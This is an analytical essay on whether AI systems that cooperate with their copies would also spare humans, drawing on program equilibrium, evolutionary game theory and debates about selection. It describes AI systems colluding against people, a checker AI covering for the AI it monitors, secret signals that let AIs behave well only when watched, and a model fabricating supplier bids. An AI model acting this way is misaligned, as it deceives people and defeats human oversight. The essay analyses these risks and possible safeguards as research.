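The same disagreement arises in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it expects you to leave a second box containing $1,000. If you treat your choice as evidence, you should take only the closed box when the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes, because the choice can't change what is already in the closed box. Fourny (2017) connects taking both boxes to the usual idea of equilibrium, in which an agent's choice is independent of the past.

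In a third approach, logical decision theory, an agent considers what its decision procedure should output, given that other agents may be running the same procedure. The post *Hofstadter's Superrationality* identifies the core idea of timeless decision theory, an earlier version of this approach, in Hofstadter's remark that his letter called for reasoning rather than choice.

Copies therefore cooperate only if their reasoning takes into account the match between them. Two copies that follow causal decision theory also match perfectly, but both defect. Developers can't assume which way an advanced AI will reason.

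Similarity can also spread doubt. In a game Hofstadter calls Wolf's Dilemma, each of twenty people can press a button to get $100 for sure. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. Holding back is worthwhile only if the chance that all nineteen others hold back is more than 10%, which requires each to be about 89% likely to do so. With a thousand players, the figure is 99.8%. A player who feels slightly tempted to press will assume that everyone else does too, which makes pressing more attractive.

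### Copies that can read each other

Agents that can read each other's code before they act don't have to guess whether they match. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) describes games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's code before choosing a move. The players are in a program equilibrium if neither could improve its expected payoff by replacing its program after seeing the other's. Even a causal decision theorist can have reason to cooperate in this setting, because changing its own program can change what the other program does.

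The simplest cooperative program, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two players who submit CliqueBot get 2 each. If either switches to a different program, the remaining CliqueBot defects, so the player who switched gets at most 1. But *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues) points out that two CliqueBots written slightly differently would defect against each other. An AI using this rule would not cooperate with its own next version, even if the update were trivial.

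Their alternative, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. If the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that will defect against it, so no program can exploit it.

The outcome is less obvious when FairBot meets itself. Each program cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so they might seem to wait for each other forever. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, settles the question. It says that if a proof system can show that a statement is true if it has a proof, then the system can prove the statement itself.

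If the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot" has a proof, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes the statement true. This implication can be proved from FairBot's code, so by Löb's theorem the statement itself can be proved. Both programs therefore find the proof and cooperate. The argument also works for FairBots written in different programming languages, so cooperation no longer requires identical code.

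This version of FairBot has unlimited time to search for proofs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies a version that considers only proofs up to a fixed length. The limited version also cooperates with itself if the limit is high enough. The paper simulates populations containing this version and seven other programs, in which programs that earn more become more common. When programs could read each other completely, every simulated population that started from a random mixture ended up fully cooperative.

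They then restricted what the programs could learn about each other. Each program received a list of possible opponents and their probabilities, and cooperated if it was confident enough that its opponent was one it would cooperate with. For programs that required 80% confidence, mutual defection was the only equilibrium when the information removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity. At 48%, full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required certainty needed complete information.

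The sharp threshold depends on an assumption Duclaux and colleagues made about the length of certain proofs, which is an unsolved problem. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to cooperation, but not through a single threshold. They acknowledge a large gap between these toy programs and language models. However, language models can reason about simple programs of this kind, and the best scored above 85% on a test of this in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*.

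### Cooperating with similar agents

Agents may know only roughly how similar they are, for instance because they come from the same code base. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that see a single number, a noisy measure of the difference between their policies.

In the simplest example, each agent has a threshold and cooperates if the measured difference between the agents is no higher than its threshold. The measured difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent. If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate.

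Suppose one player lowers its threshold to 0.9. It now defects 20% of the time, but the other agent notices the difference and defects 10% of the time. Under the standard payoffs, the player gains 0.2 from its own defections and loses 0.2 from the other's, so it breaks even. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, though only just. If an agent's cooperation were worth 3 to the other instead of 2, lowering the threshold would leave the player 0.1 worse off.

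Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, with a suitable measure of how different the players are, similarity can support much the same wide range of outcomes as repeated play. They then asked which outcomes a natural measure would favour. If the measure meets certain conditions, the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff in games like the prisoner's dilemma, where both have the same options and payoffs, because a player who was getting less could copy the other's policy.

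A more complicated prisoner's dilemma tested whether neural networks could learn this behaviour. Networks cooperated by approximating one mathematical function and defected by approximating another. Each scored −1 if both cooperated and −5 if both defected. Each network received a noisy measure of how much its outputs differed from the other's.

The researchers first trained each network separately to do well against a copy of itself and against randomly generated networks. Each network learned to cooperate when the measured difference was low and to move towards defection as it rose. The researchers then trained two of these networks against each other, with each taking turns to improve its own payoff. In 26 of 28 runs, the networks settled into partial cooperation. The average payoff across all 28 runs was about −2.8, slightly closer to full cooperation than to full defection. In 26 runs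 without the first stage, the networks generally ended in mutual defection and averaged about −5.3.

The first stage mattered because cooperating with similar agents benefits an agent only if the other agent already does the same. A network that starts with random behaviour is unlikely to discover this by chance. Even after the first stage, the networks quickly became less cooperative once they trained against each other. The experiments show that selfish training can preserve part of a cooperative disposition, but developers had to instil it first.

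### Copying as reproduction

Copying also affects which types of agent become common. Suppose an agent meets its own type with probability *r* and otherwise meets an agent chosen at random from the population. This tendency of like to meet like is called assortment. If a fraction *x* of the population cooperates, the expected payoffs are:

- Cooperator: 2*r* + (1 − *r*) × 2*x*
- Defector: *r* + (1 − *r*) × (1 + 2*x*)

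The cooperator's payoff minus the defector's is 2*r* − 1, whatever the value of *x*. If agents with higher payoffs produce more copies, cooperators' share of the population grows when *r* exceeds one half.

This is a case of Hamilton's rule, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed in 1964 to explain why animals help their relatives. Helping spreads if *r* × *b* > *c*, where *r* is how closely related the two animals are, *b* is the benefit to the recipient and *c* is the loss to the helper. Here *b* is 2 and *c* is 1, so helping a full sibling, for whom *r* is one half, would just break even. Two copies of a program are as closely related as possible, with an *r* of 1, so the rule favors helping.

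The threshold is the same as for an agent that treats its choice as evidence about its partner's choice. When *r* is 0.6, a cooperator's partner is 60 percentage points more likely to cooperate than a defector's partner. Assortment requires only that successful agents be copied, so the agents don't need to understand any of this.

Whether people benefit depends on whether an AI can tell them apart from its copies. Suppose 60% of an AI's encounters are with its own copies and 40% are with people, who always cooperate.

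| The AI's behaviour | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Defects against everyone | 1.8 |
| Cooperates with everyone | 2 |
| Cooperates with copies and exploits people | 2.4 |

An AI that had to treat humans and its own copies alike would do better by cooperating, and humans would share the benefit. But a capable AI could usually tell humans from its copies, and it would then do best by exploiting the humans.

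### The argument that humans are left out

Some people hope that an AI sophisticated enough to cooperate with its copies would also spare humanity. Critics who accept logical decision theory reply that the theory gives an AI no reason to spare humans. Their argument has five steps.

1. The AI cooperates only to get more of what it wants. A paperclip-making AI cooperates with a copy because doing so yields more paperclips, and it has no general fondness for cooperation.

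2. Cooperation helps only if the other agent's choice depends on the AI's own. Against a rock with the word "cooperate" painted on it, the AI does best by defecting.

3. People's choices don't depend on the AI's in the required way. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that an AI will share half of all future resources with humanity. The company releases it, reasoning that an expected quarter is more than a rival's AI would offer. An AI that planned to keep everything would look the same and would also be released, and it would end up with twice as much.

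4. The AI can't easily solve this by making itself easier to understand. An honest AI has reason to show people that it will keep a bargain, but a dishonest one gains even more by appearing honest. It might also include a hidden component that only more capable AIs could recognise, then cooperate with them while cheating people.

5. People able to overcome all this wouldn't need the bargain. They would have to predict from an AI's internal workings what it would do much later, and specify exactly what they wanted in return. With that much knowledge, they could probably build an AI that wanted to help them in the first place.

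The critics apply this argument even to small acts of generosity. One star system might be a 10⁻²⁴ share of the resources within an AI's reach, so the AI might spare it if there were even a tiny chance that people had made the AI's release depend on whether it would keep a promise. But the AI could study what people had checked. Reducing that chance to 10⁻²⁴ would take about as much evidence as 80 coin tosses provide, which critics think a superintelligence could gather.

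The second step follows from the payoffs. An agent that cooperates 95% of the time whatever the AI does is close to an unconditional cooperator, and the AI gains 1 by exploiting it. LaVictoire and colleagues consider such exploitation desirable in a program. They object that FairBot passes up an easy gain by cooperating with unconditional cooperators, and they propose PrudentBot, which exploits them.

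PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. It therefore cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against a program that always cooperates. To explain why this is reasonable, LaVictoire and colleagues compare the program that always cooperates to a cold virus, which "cooperates" by not mutating into something worse. Nobody thinks they should repay the virus by infecting their friends. People who used an AI without being able to check it would be in the same position as the virus.

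A theorem by Duclaux and colleagues supports the third step. If both players can change what their programs do without the other noticing, submitting programs adds no pure-strategy outcomes to those of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, one player who can do this is enough to prevent cooperation. If a person can't tell an AI that will cooperate from one that will defect, the AI can switch to defection without changing what the person does. It therefore defects, and a person who expects this defects too.

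The argument is strongest for a single irreversible decision about an AI that could then take everything. In everyday dealings, people can respond to what a system has already done, as in the repeated game, without inspecting its reasoning. The last step is also disputable, because checking a narrow promise may be much easier than instilling good values. For example, a customer can check that a parcel has arrived without knowing the seller's motives.

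### Do people resemble AI systems closely enough?

One reply is that AI systems are more like humans than the critics assume. Neural networks are partly inspired by the brain, and language models learn from a large amount of human writing. If AI systems reason as people do, an AI's choice might be evidence of how people will choose.

The resemblance would have to be very close. Hofstadter's players were all human and received the same letter, but two of them picked at random would have chosen the same move only about 56% of the time, well below 75%. Even that figure mostly reflects how many of them defected. An AI would also face a different decision from a human's, because it might be able to copy itself, read other systems and survive a conflict.

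A model trained on human writing may write like a person but decide differently when it has much more power. Even if it did decide as people do, it might have inherited human habits of cooperation without the conditions that made them beneficial. Those habits may have developed because neighbours shared genes and imitated each other, so cooperators often met other cooperators. If the model was kind to people without those conditions, its kindness would come from a trained value and have little to do with its similarity to humans.

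### Could AI systems vouch for one another?

Another reply is that a second AI could read the first one for people. Suppose a person cooperates with an AI only when the second AI predicts that it will cooperate, and these predictions are right 95% of the time. The first AI then expects a payoff of 1.9 from cooperating and 1.1 from defecting. The person's choice now depends on what the first AI will do, which is the link the critics said was missing.

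But the checker might cover for the AI. If it does so with probability *z* and otherwise reports as before, the AI has reason to cheat once *z* exceeds about 44%. A copy of the AI would be an especially bad checker, because it would be most willing to lie in the cases where the AI planned to cheat.

Using a different model doesn't remove the problem, because programs don't have to be identical to cooperate. Developers already propose safety methods in which one AI challenges or monitors another. Duclaux and colleagues point out that if each AI is individually tempted to report the other, mutual cooperation means neither reports. Knowing more about each other then makes it easier for the AIs to conspire against people. Duclaux and colleagues cite the July attack on Hugging Face, in which some agents ended their own runs to obtain information for others.

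Their theorem suggests a possible safeguard, which is to let the checker read the AI but prevent the AI from reading the checker. The AI then can't make its behaviour depend on whether the checker plans to stay silent. If reporting earns a reward, the checker does better by reporting. This works only if the AI can't find out who reported it and retaliate in later dealings.

Machine-checked proofs could also show how an agent will behave. Duclaux and colleagues used an AI agent to find some of their proofs about how programs would behave, then checked them with the Lean kernel, a small piece of software. A person can rely on such a proof without trusting the AI that found it. But nobody can yet prove comparable claims about a large language model, and someone would still have to define "treats people well" precisely enough for a computer to check.

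### Making people part of the rule

Copies could protect people without resembling them if each copy cooperated only with copies that treat people well. For example, a program could always cooperate with people, and cooperate with another AI only if it can prove that the other AI will cooperate both with it and with people. Two such programs would cooperate with each other, by the same reasoning as for FairBot.

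Suppose 80% of an AI's encounters are with other AIs and 20% are with people. The people can't tell the AIs apart, and they cooperate with all of them. The alternative is PrudentBot, which exploits people and cooperates with other PrudentBots.

| Rule that the other AIs follow | Payoff from following it too | Payoff from switching to the other rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate only with AIs that treat people well | 2 | 1.4 |
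| PrudentBot | 2.2 | 1.2 |

When the protective rule is common, an AI that exploits people gains 1 in each encounter with a person but loses 1 in each encounter with another AI, and it meets other AIs more often. The rule stops protecting people if more than half of what is at stake for an AI comes from them. Those who doubt that AIs will spare humanity expect something like this, because an AI able to seize everything people control might gain more from that than from all its dealings with other AIs.

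The rule that protects people and the rule that exploits them are both equilibria, and the AI systems earn more under the one that exploits people. They can more easily sustain whichever rule they already share if they can recognise and read each other. Copying therefore strengthens cooperation among AIs by default, but it strengthens cooperation with people only if developers establish the protective rule first and a few systems following another rule can't displace it.

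## Can defectors spread in a population of cooperators?

A rule that protects people can disappear even if it is an equilibrium among AI systems. In an equilibrium, no agent gains by being the only one to depart from the rule, but it may not lose anything by doing so. In a large population, these harmless departures can build up until agents benefit from harmful ones.

Evolutionary game theory studies how strategies spread through a population. Each agent follows a fixed strategy, and strategies with higher payoffs become more common. Among AI systems, this could happen because companies run more copies of a profitable model, customers switch to it, or rival developers imitate it.

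### How cooperation takes hold

In this example, agents meet at random, with no assortment to bring copies together, and play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs and a continuation probability of 0.9. Conditional cooperators play tit for tat, unconditional cooperators always cooperate, and defectors always defect. Each cell in the table gives the expected total payoff for the agent named on the left.

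| | With a conditional cooperator | With an unconditional cooperator | With a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Conditional cooperator** | 20 | 20 | 9 |
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| **Defector** | 12 | 30 | 10 |

Suppose at first that nobody cooperates unconditionally. If conditional cooperators make up a fraction *x* of the population and defectors the rest, their expected payoffs are:

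- Conditional cooperator: 20*x* + 9(1 − *x*)
- Defector: 12*x* + 10(1 − *x*)

Conditional cooperators earn more when *x* is above one ninth. Below that, they meet each other too rarely to make up for what they lose to defectors in the first round.

Replicator dynamics describe how the shares then change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) sets out a version in which a type's share in the next generation is its present share multiplied by its payoff and divided by the population's average payoff. Conditional cooperators that start at 20% rise to 21.2% in the next generation, pass 50% after ten generations and pass 90% after sixteen, but they die out if they start at 10%.

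Longer relationships make it easier for cooperation to start. With 100 expected rounds instead of ten, conditional cooperators need to make up only about 1% of the population.

### How cooperation can decay unnoticed

Once conditional cooperators are common, a rare defector earns 12 while everyone else earns 20, so defectors can't invade directly. Evolutionary stability is a stricter requirement, because it applies to every possible alternative. By the biologist Maynard Smith's definition, strategy A is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy B, one of these conditions holds:

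- A earns more against A than B does.
- A and B earn the same against A, but A earns more against B than B earns against itself.

Tit for tat fails this test because unconditional cooperators do just as well. Conditional and unconditional cooperators each earn 20 with their own type and with the other, so their payoffs and behaviour are identical until a defector appears. Theorists call tit for tat neutrally stable, meaning that no rare alternative does better but some do equally well.

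The share of unconditional cooperators can therefore change by chance, a process called neutral drift. For example, a company might save computing time by removing the part of its AI that remembers and punishes cheats, and it would notice no difference if nobody was cheating.

When unconditional cooperators make up a fraction *y* of the population and conditional cooperators the rest, a lone defector earns 30*y* + 12(1 − *y*). This exceeds the 20 that a cooperator earns when *y* is above four ninths. Longer relationships raise this threshold only slightly, and it stays below one half however many rounds the agents expect.

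Defectors can spread once unconditional cooperators exceed four ninths of the population, but they don't necessarily take over. They exploit unconditional cooperators and reduce their share, after which conditional cooperators can recover. If a few defectors arrive when unconditional cooperators make up 60% of the population, then under replicator dynamics the defectors grow to about 12% before dying out, and unconditional cooperators fall to about 26%. Under these payoffs, a few defectors can take over permanently only if unconditional cooperators have drifted above eight ninths, which leaves too few conditional cooperators to recover.

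Occasional defectors can protect cooperation, because each failed invasion removes some of the agents that would have made the next one easier. Cooperation is more vulnerable after a long period without defectors, when agents have had no reason to keep the ability to punish.

### What the theorems establish

No change of strategy fully solves this problem. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, argued that no pure strategy, meaning one that doesn't randomise, is evolutionarily stable. They thought this cast doubt on several of Axelrod's conclusions about how reciprocity evolves.

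Failing the test doesn't always matter, because a neutral alternative can drift in without leading to anything worse. *Robustness against indirect invasions* (van Veelen, 2012) distinguishes this harmless drift from an indirect invasion, in which the neutral alternative gives a second newcomer an advantage it would not otherwise have had. Unconditional cooperators, for example, can give defectors such an advantage. García and van Veelen (2016) proved in *In and out of equilibrium I* that when the continuation probability is high enough, every equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma is open to indirect invasion.

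Their result also applies to populations of defectors. Suppose some agents play suspicious tit for tat, which defects in the first round and then copies its partner. Among defectors they always defect, so they earn the same as defectors and their share too can grow by chance. Residents of both types earn 10 with each other. A newcomer that cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies its partner earns 8.1 with a defector but 18 with a suspicious agent. Once suspicious agents exceed about 19% of the population, the newcomer does better than the residents and cooperation can spread.

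The theory therefore predicts that populations will move back and forth between cooperation and defection. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes simulations of populations of 512 and 1,024 simple programs with no size limit. In each generation, programs with higher payoffs had more offspring, and one offspring in 10,000 changed at random. Cooperation repeatedly spread through the population and collapsed. Since the theorem covers strategies of any complexity, greater intelligence alone wouldn't end the cycle. The researchers expected the way new strategies arise to matter more.

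In a population that never makes mistakes, there is no occasion to punish, so agents that would punish behave the same way as those that wouldn't. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* shows that if agents always have some chance of defecting or cooperating by accident, a pure strategy can be evolutionarily stable, but only if it is the best reply to itself after every possible history of play.

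Tit for tat doesn't meet that condition, because an agent does better to forgive a single defection. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* also describes how one accidental defection can trap two tit-for-tat players in a long feud, while unconditional cooperators carry on as before. Such mistakes give unconditional cooperators an advantage, so they no longer need luck to spread. A commenter on *Half-baked alignment idea* worried about similar errors with people, such as an AI that mistakes a friendly pat on the back for an attack and treats it as grounds to retaliate.

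How often cooperation collapses also depends on which new strategies are likely to appear. Most models assume that any strategy can turn into any other with equal probability. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, tried other plausible assumptions and found less cooperation, both in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and in a game where agents could give up some of their own payoff to punish others. Developers have some control over which strategies appear in AI systems. If they test every new version to confirm that it still punishes cheats, they can stop the drift away from punishment before any cheats arrive.

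### When the victims are people

In the models discussed so far, a defector harms the agents that might punish it. An AI that cooperates with every other AI and exploits only people does not harm the other AIs, so they have no reason of their own to retaliate. It earns as much from them as any other AI does, and it also keeps whatever it takes from people.

Suppose all AI systems cooperate with each other by default but differ in how they treat people. Exploiters gain 2 by cheating people. Bystanders treat people well and cooperate with any AI. Enforcers treat people well but refuse to cooperate with exploiters, so when the two meet, each gets 10 instead of 20. Exploiters do better than bystanders whenever enforcers make up less than 20% of the population, the same threshold as for a single watcher in the earlier example of hidden enforcers.

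While there are no exploiters, enforcers and bystanders both earn 20, and the enforcers' share can drift. When exploiters appear, enforcers earn less than bystanders, because only enforcers give up profitable dealings. Each invasion therefore leaves enforcers less common relative to bystanders, which makes the population worse at protecting people. In the ordinary game, an invasion by defectors instead leaves conditional cooperators more common relative to unconditional ones.

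For example, if 30% of the population are enforcers and exploiters arrive as 1%, the exploiters die out but the enforcers fall to about 28%. If exploiters arrive as 3%, the enforcers drop below 20% before the exploiters can die out, and the exploiters take over.

People could reverse this by paying enforcers more than 10 for each refusal, so that enforcers gain on bystanders with every invasion. The payments must continue for as long as exploiters might appear, and people must be able to afford them. Without the payments, the scheme works only if developers keep replacing the enforcers that competition removes.

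Research on human punishment gives limited reassurance. In one model from *The problem of opportunity* (Goodman, 2023), agents who cooperate and punish those who don't can remove overt free riders and keep cooperation high. But an AI that exploits people has good reason to do it covertly.

### The secret handshake

Agents that can recognise each other may escape an equilibrium that none of them could escape alone. In *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990), Robson described how a few newcomers could do this in a population of defectors. The newcomers share a signal that doesn't lower their payoffs. They cooperate with anyone who gives the signal and defect against everyone else.

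In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the newcomers earn 2 with each other and 1 with the residents, who earn 1 with everyone. The newcomers do better than the residents however few they are, so they don't need to reach a threshold like one ninth. But an impostor who gives the signal and then defects does better still, earning 3 with each newcomer. Robson concluded that cooperation in the single-round game could only be temporary.

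In the repeated game, the newcomers can give the signal and then play tit for tat. An impostor now earns 12 from them, while they earn 20 from each other. Robson thought this seemed to make the evolution of cooperation "ultimately inevitable". His conclusion depends on a signal that doesn't lower the sender's payoff and that the residents neither use nor react to. García and van Veelen's later result also means that cooperation may not last once it has evolved.

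In *Cooperation, secret handshakes, and imitation in the prisoners' dilemma*, Wiseman and Yilankaya allowed the signal to reduce the sender's payoff. If it reduces the payoff by 0.1 a round, for example, newcomers in the single-round game gain from it only once they make up 10% of the population. They found that as new types become extremely rare, the population still cooperates a positive fraction of the time.

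This helps AI systems cooperate with each other but could harm people. As in the earlier comparison with PrudentBot, AI systems can earn slightly more under a rule that exploits people than under one that protects them, and newcomers like Robson's can move a population from the protective rule to the exploitative one. AI systems that shared a secret signal could treat people well when outsiders were watching and exploit them when only members of their own group were. They would earn as much as everyone else in the first case and more in the second, so even a small group would have an advantage.

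An AI could help people by learning the defectors' signal, posing as one of them, and reporting what it saw. Defectors would then fear each other. As with hidden enforcers, a small share of informers could be enough to deter the rest.

Members could respond by changing the signal. In *Chromodynamics of Cooperation in Finite Populations*, cooperators stay ahead of defectors by continually adopting new tags, which work as signals. They succeed in one version of the model if

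*b* / *c* > (*K* + 1) / (*K* − 1)

where *K* is the number of possible tags, and *b* and *c* are the benefit and cost of cooperating, as before. With the standard payoffs, four tags are enough. Members of an exploiting group might lose their informers in the same way, and AI systems that exchange long messages have far more than four signals to choose from.

### Why policing leaves some rogues

Policing seldom removes every offender, because it becomes less worthwhile as offenders become rarer. In ozb's training environment, agents punish anyone who harms the members standing in for humans. A critic predicted a permanent balance between rogues and police. Agents would stay good at catching rogues only while rogues existed, because training would otherwise discard the skill. Deception and detection both use resources, so each side would stop improving when the next improvement would take more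 resources than it was worth. Some rogues would be caught and others would benefit, much as in human societies. ozb agreed, but expected this balance to be better than any plausible alternative.

Suppose an AI loses 1 point by checking whether another has mistreated someone, and gains 10 if it catches a rogue. Checking is worthwhile only if at least 10% of agents are rogues. If a rogue gains 2 points by exploiting a person and loses 10 when caught, exploitation is worthwhile only if others check less than 20% of the time. The population is in balance when 10% of agents are rogues and the others check 20% of the time, although both figures may keep rising and falling around those levels.

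Harsher penalties don't reduce the number of rogues in this example. If a rogue loses 20 when caught, checking 10% of the time is enough to deter it, so the others check less and the share of rogues stays at 10%. The share at the balance point falls to 1% if an agent loses only 0.1 for each check it makes, or if the reward for catching a rogue is ten times larger.

Checks may not stay easy, though. In the discussion under *Half-baked alignment idea*, a commenter pointed out that an agent who discovers a new form of deception can use it freely until the others learn to detect it. Training might then produce AI systems that were both highly deceptive and highly suspicious. ozb replied that altruism is hard to fake, which gives truly altruistic agents an advantage. The same commenter also imagined an AI building a swarm of simple, loyal AIs to outvote everyone else. That would defeat any scheme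 that relied on the balance of types, because the AI could change the balance without earning more than its rivals. Another participant answered that votes should belong to humans, who would decide how much authority to give each AI.

People tolerate a steady amount of shoplifting because a theft today doesn't prevent shops from opening tomorrow. A share of rogues that is acceptable when the harm is recoverable may be far too high if a single success is irreversible. Suppose there are a million AI systems and 1% are rogues, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a disaster from which humanity can't recover. The risk is about 1% a year, or 39% over fifty years. To keep the fifty-year risk below 1%, no more than about 200 of the million could be rogues.

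With 200 rogues in a million, a checker who earned 10 per catch would check only if each check cost 0.002 or less. Private incentives are therefore unlikely to bring the number of rogues low enough, and someone would have to pay for checks that almost never find a rogue. The alternative is to reduce what a single rogue can do, for instance by making sure no AI can cause such a disaster without help from many others.

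### Does competition favour selfish AI systems?

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks expects competition to work against people in the long run. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argued that AI systems will evolve by natural selection and acquire the drives typical of evolved creatures, including self-preservation, dominance and the accumulation of resources. Natural selection can occur outside biology because it needs only variation, some inheritance of traits from one generation to the next, and differences in how widely the variants spread.

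*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's argument, counts a trait as selfish if it expands AI systems' influence at people's expense, whether or not the AI intends this. For example, an AI counts as selfish if it helps people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to understand, because people then have less control. Such an AI could be popular with its customers and cooperate with every other AI, so the penalties that sustain cooperation among AI systems wouldn't apply to it.

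The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that evolution guided by intelligent agents is more like domestication than natural selection. People choose which AI systems to copy, and they can choose docile and obedient ones, as breeders do with animals. Even fierce market competition needn't favour selfishness if customers want the opposite. Boudry still calls selection a proven mechanism for producing selfish and aggressive creatures, in software as well as in biology, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026).

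Domestication works on traits that the breeder can see and cares about. A company that chose models by their profits in the vending-machine simulation would have favoured Claude Opus 5 even though it fabricated supplier bids. Customers have less reason to reject an AI that cheats other people on their behalf than one that cheats them. Boudry and Friederich's reply is therefore strongest where buyers bear the harm, and it weakens if AI systems take over choosing and training their successors.

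A related worry is that agents with unlimited aims will outcompete those with limited ones. One forum commenter compared this to human society, where the people with the most impact tend to be the most ambitious. If every AI community but one limits itself, the one that doesn't gains a large advantage. Suppose most AI systems spend part of their income on human welfare and grow by 5% a period, while a few reinvest everything and grow by 10%. If those few start with 1% of all resources, they will hold more than half after 99 periods, without attacking or cheating anyone.

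Millidge, in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, is more hopeful about competition. He argues that harsh competition produced people's kindness, friendship and anger at cheats, because groups that cooperate defeat individuals who don't. He also doubts that one type would take over everything. As a species becomes common, others gain by specialising against it, which is one reason the ocean contains many kinds of plankton rather than just one. If someone built an AI that wanted only paperclips, the other AI systems would have strong reasons to band together and stop it.

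Millidge expects cooperative values to evolve only among agents that have roughly equal power, chances to benefit from trade, good communication, and memories long enough to support reputations. The agents must also face some risk of deception, since many human values exist to discourage it. And they must lack the computing power to work out in every case whether cheating would benefit them, so that they rely on general rules such as not stealing.

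Advanced AI systems might not meet several of these conditions. They could differ greatly in power, read each other's minds or merge into a single agent. Millidge points out that the most powerful agent may still be weaker than all the others combined, so coalitions are possible even when power is unequal. If AI systems merged into larger minds, he expects those minds to face an equivalent of cancer, in which some members reproduce for their own benefit.

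Commenters on the talk questioned whether cooperation among AI systems would help people. AI systems might develop trust, reputations and coalitions that exclude humans, just as companies have reputations and sign contracts without anyone caring about a company for its own sake. Another commenter expected an AI to drop a habit of friendliness that was merely useful as easily as people switch to a better appointment calendar. Millidge conceded that cooperation may be a common result of competition but "doesn't have to involve humans".

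Millidge's examples are good evidence for the narrower claim that competition has often produced cooperation among agents that could help or hurt each other. For this to apply to people and AI systems, people would need to remain able to help or hurt the AI systems. Millidge suggests connecting human brains directly to AI systems so that humans can take part on more equal terms, but that technology would have to improve as fast as the AI systems did.

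The forum writer who answered the worry about unlimited ambition put more weight on the environment in which agents compete. In that view, ambitious agents win where attack is easier than defence, so people should develop technologies that make defence easier. Suppose an attack uses 1 unit of resources and captures 3 if it succeeds. Attacking is profitable when the chance of success is above one third, and better defences could push the chance below that. Cooperative communities with limited aims would then keep what they had, and an ambitious agent would do best by joining them.

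Better defences don't stop an ambitious AI from growing faster, as the 10% growers do in the earlier example. The slower communities may not mind if they can protect their holdings and keep growing at 5%, but they would object if both groups needed the same limited land or energy, because the faster growers could outbid them for whatever came up for sale.

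## Does the disposition last when a system can modify itself?

In the models of competition described so far, each agent has a fixed strategy, and the population changes because some agents multiply faster than others. But a capable AI might also rewrite its own goals, code or decision rule, or build a successor that differs in any of these. Either could remove a cooperative disposition even if no rival was displacing the AI.

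An AI that cares about people has a reason to go on caring, because it judges any change to its goals by the goals it has now. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) gives the example of an AI that wants paperclips and considers wanting thumbtacks instead. It would choose whichever goal leads to more paperclips, which is usually the one it already has.

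Suppose an AI gives a person's payoff 0.6 times the weight of its own, and the person cooperates in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. If the AI also cooperates, each gets 2, which the AI values at 3.2 in total. If it deleted its concern for the person, it would defect and get 3 while the person got nothing. The AI currently values that outcome at only 3, so it keeps its concern.

An AI that cooperates as a strategy has no such reason. It judges a change to itself by whether the change serves its other goals, and cooperation is only a means to those goals. If it learns that the current round is the last, dropping the strategy raises its payoff by 1, and it loses nothing it cares about.

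Strategic cooperation is easier to recover, though, if a rewrite removes it by mistake. A strategic AI could work out again that cooperation benefits it, if it still does, while an AI that lost its concern for people would have no reason to want it back. But an AI that cares about people will also try harder to prevent the loss. If each rewrite has a 1% chance of removing the disposition, an AI has about a 37% chance of keeping it through 100 rewrites. If the AI's precautions cut the risk to 0.1% per rewrite, that chance rises to about 90%.

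### Gauthier's case for binding oneself

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that a self-interested agent can gain by becoming the kind of agent that doesn't cheat, even when cheating would benefit it. He compared a straightforward maximiser, which always does whatever benefits it most, with a constrained maximiser, which keeps agreements with others who keep theirs and acts like a straightforward maximiser with everyone else. MacIntosh, in *Two Gauthiers?*, explains that Gauthier thought it rational to acquire the constrained disposition, because it brings the best results an agent can realistically get, and rational to act on it once acquired.

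Constrained maximisation goes further than reciprocity. A straightforward maximiser and a constrained maximiser might both play tit for tat in a long series of rounds. But in a round that both players know is the last, the straightforward maximiser defects, while the constrained maximiser still cooperates if it expects the other player to be constrained too.

The argument depends on agents being able to recognise each other's dispositions. Gauthier called an agent transparent if others can see its intentions completely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, nobody thinks people are transparent, but people predict each other well enough to be at least "translucent". Firms and countries may be more transparent than individuals because they may have to deliberate in public.

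How well must agents recognise each other? Under the standard payoffs, suppose a fraction *r* of the population are constrained maximisers. Two of them who meet have a probability *p* of recognising each other and cooperating. A constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward one has a probability *q* of misreading it and being exploited. In all other cases both defect and get 1. The expected payoffs are:

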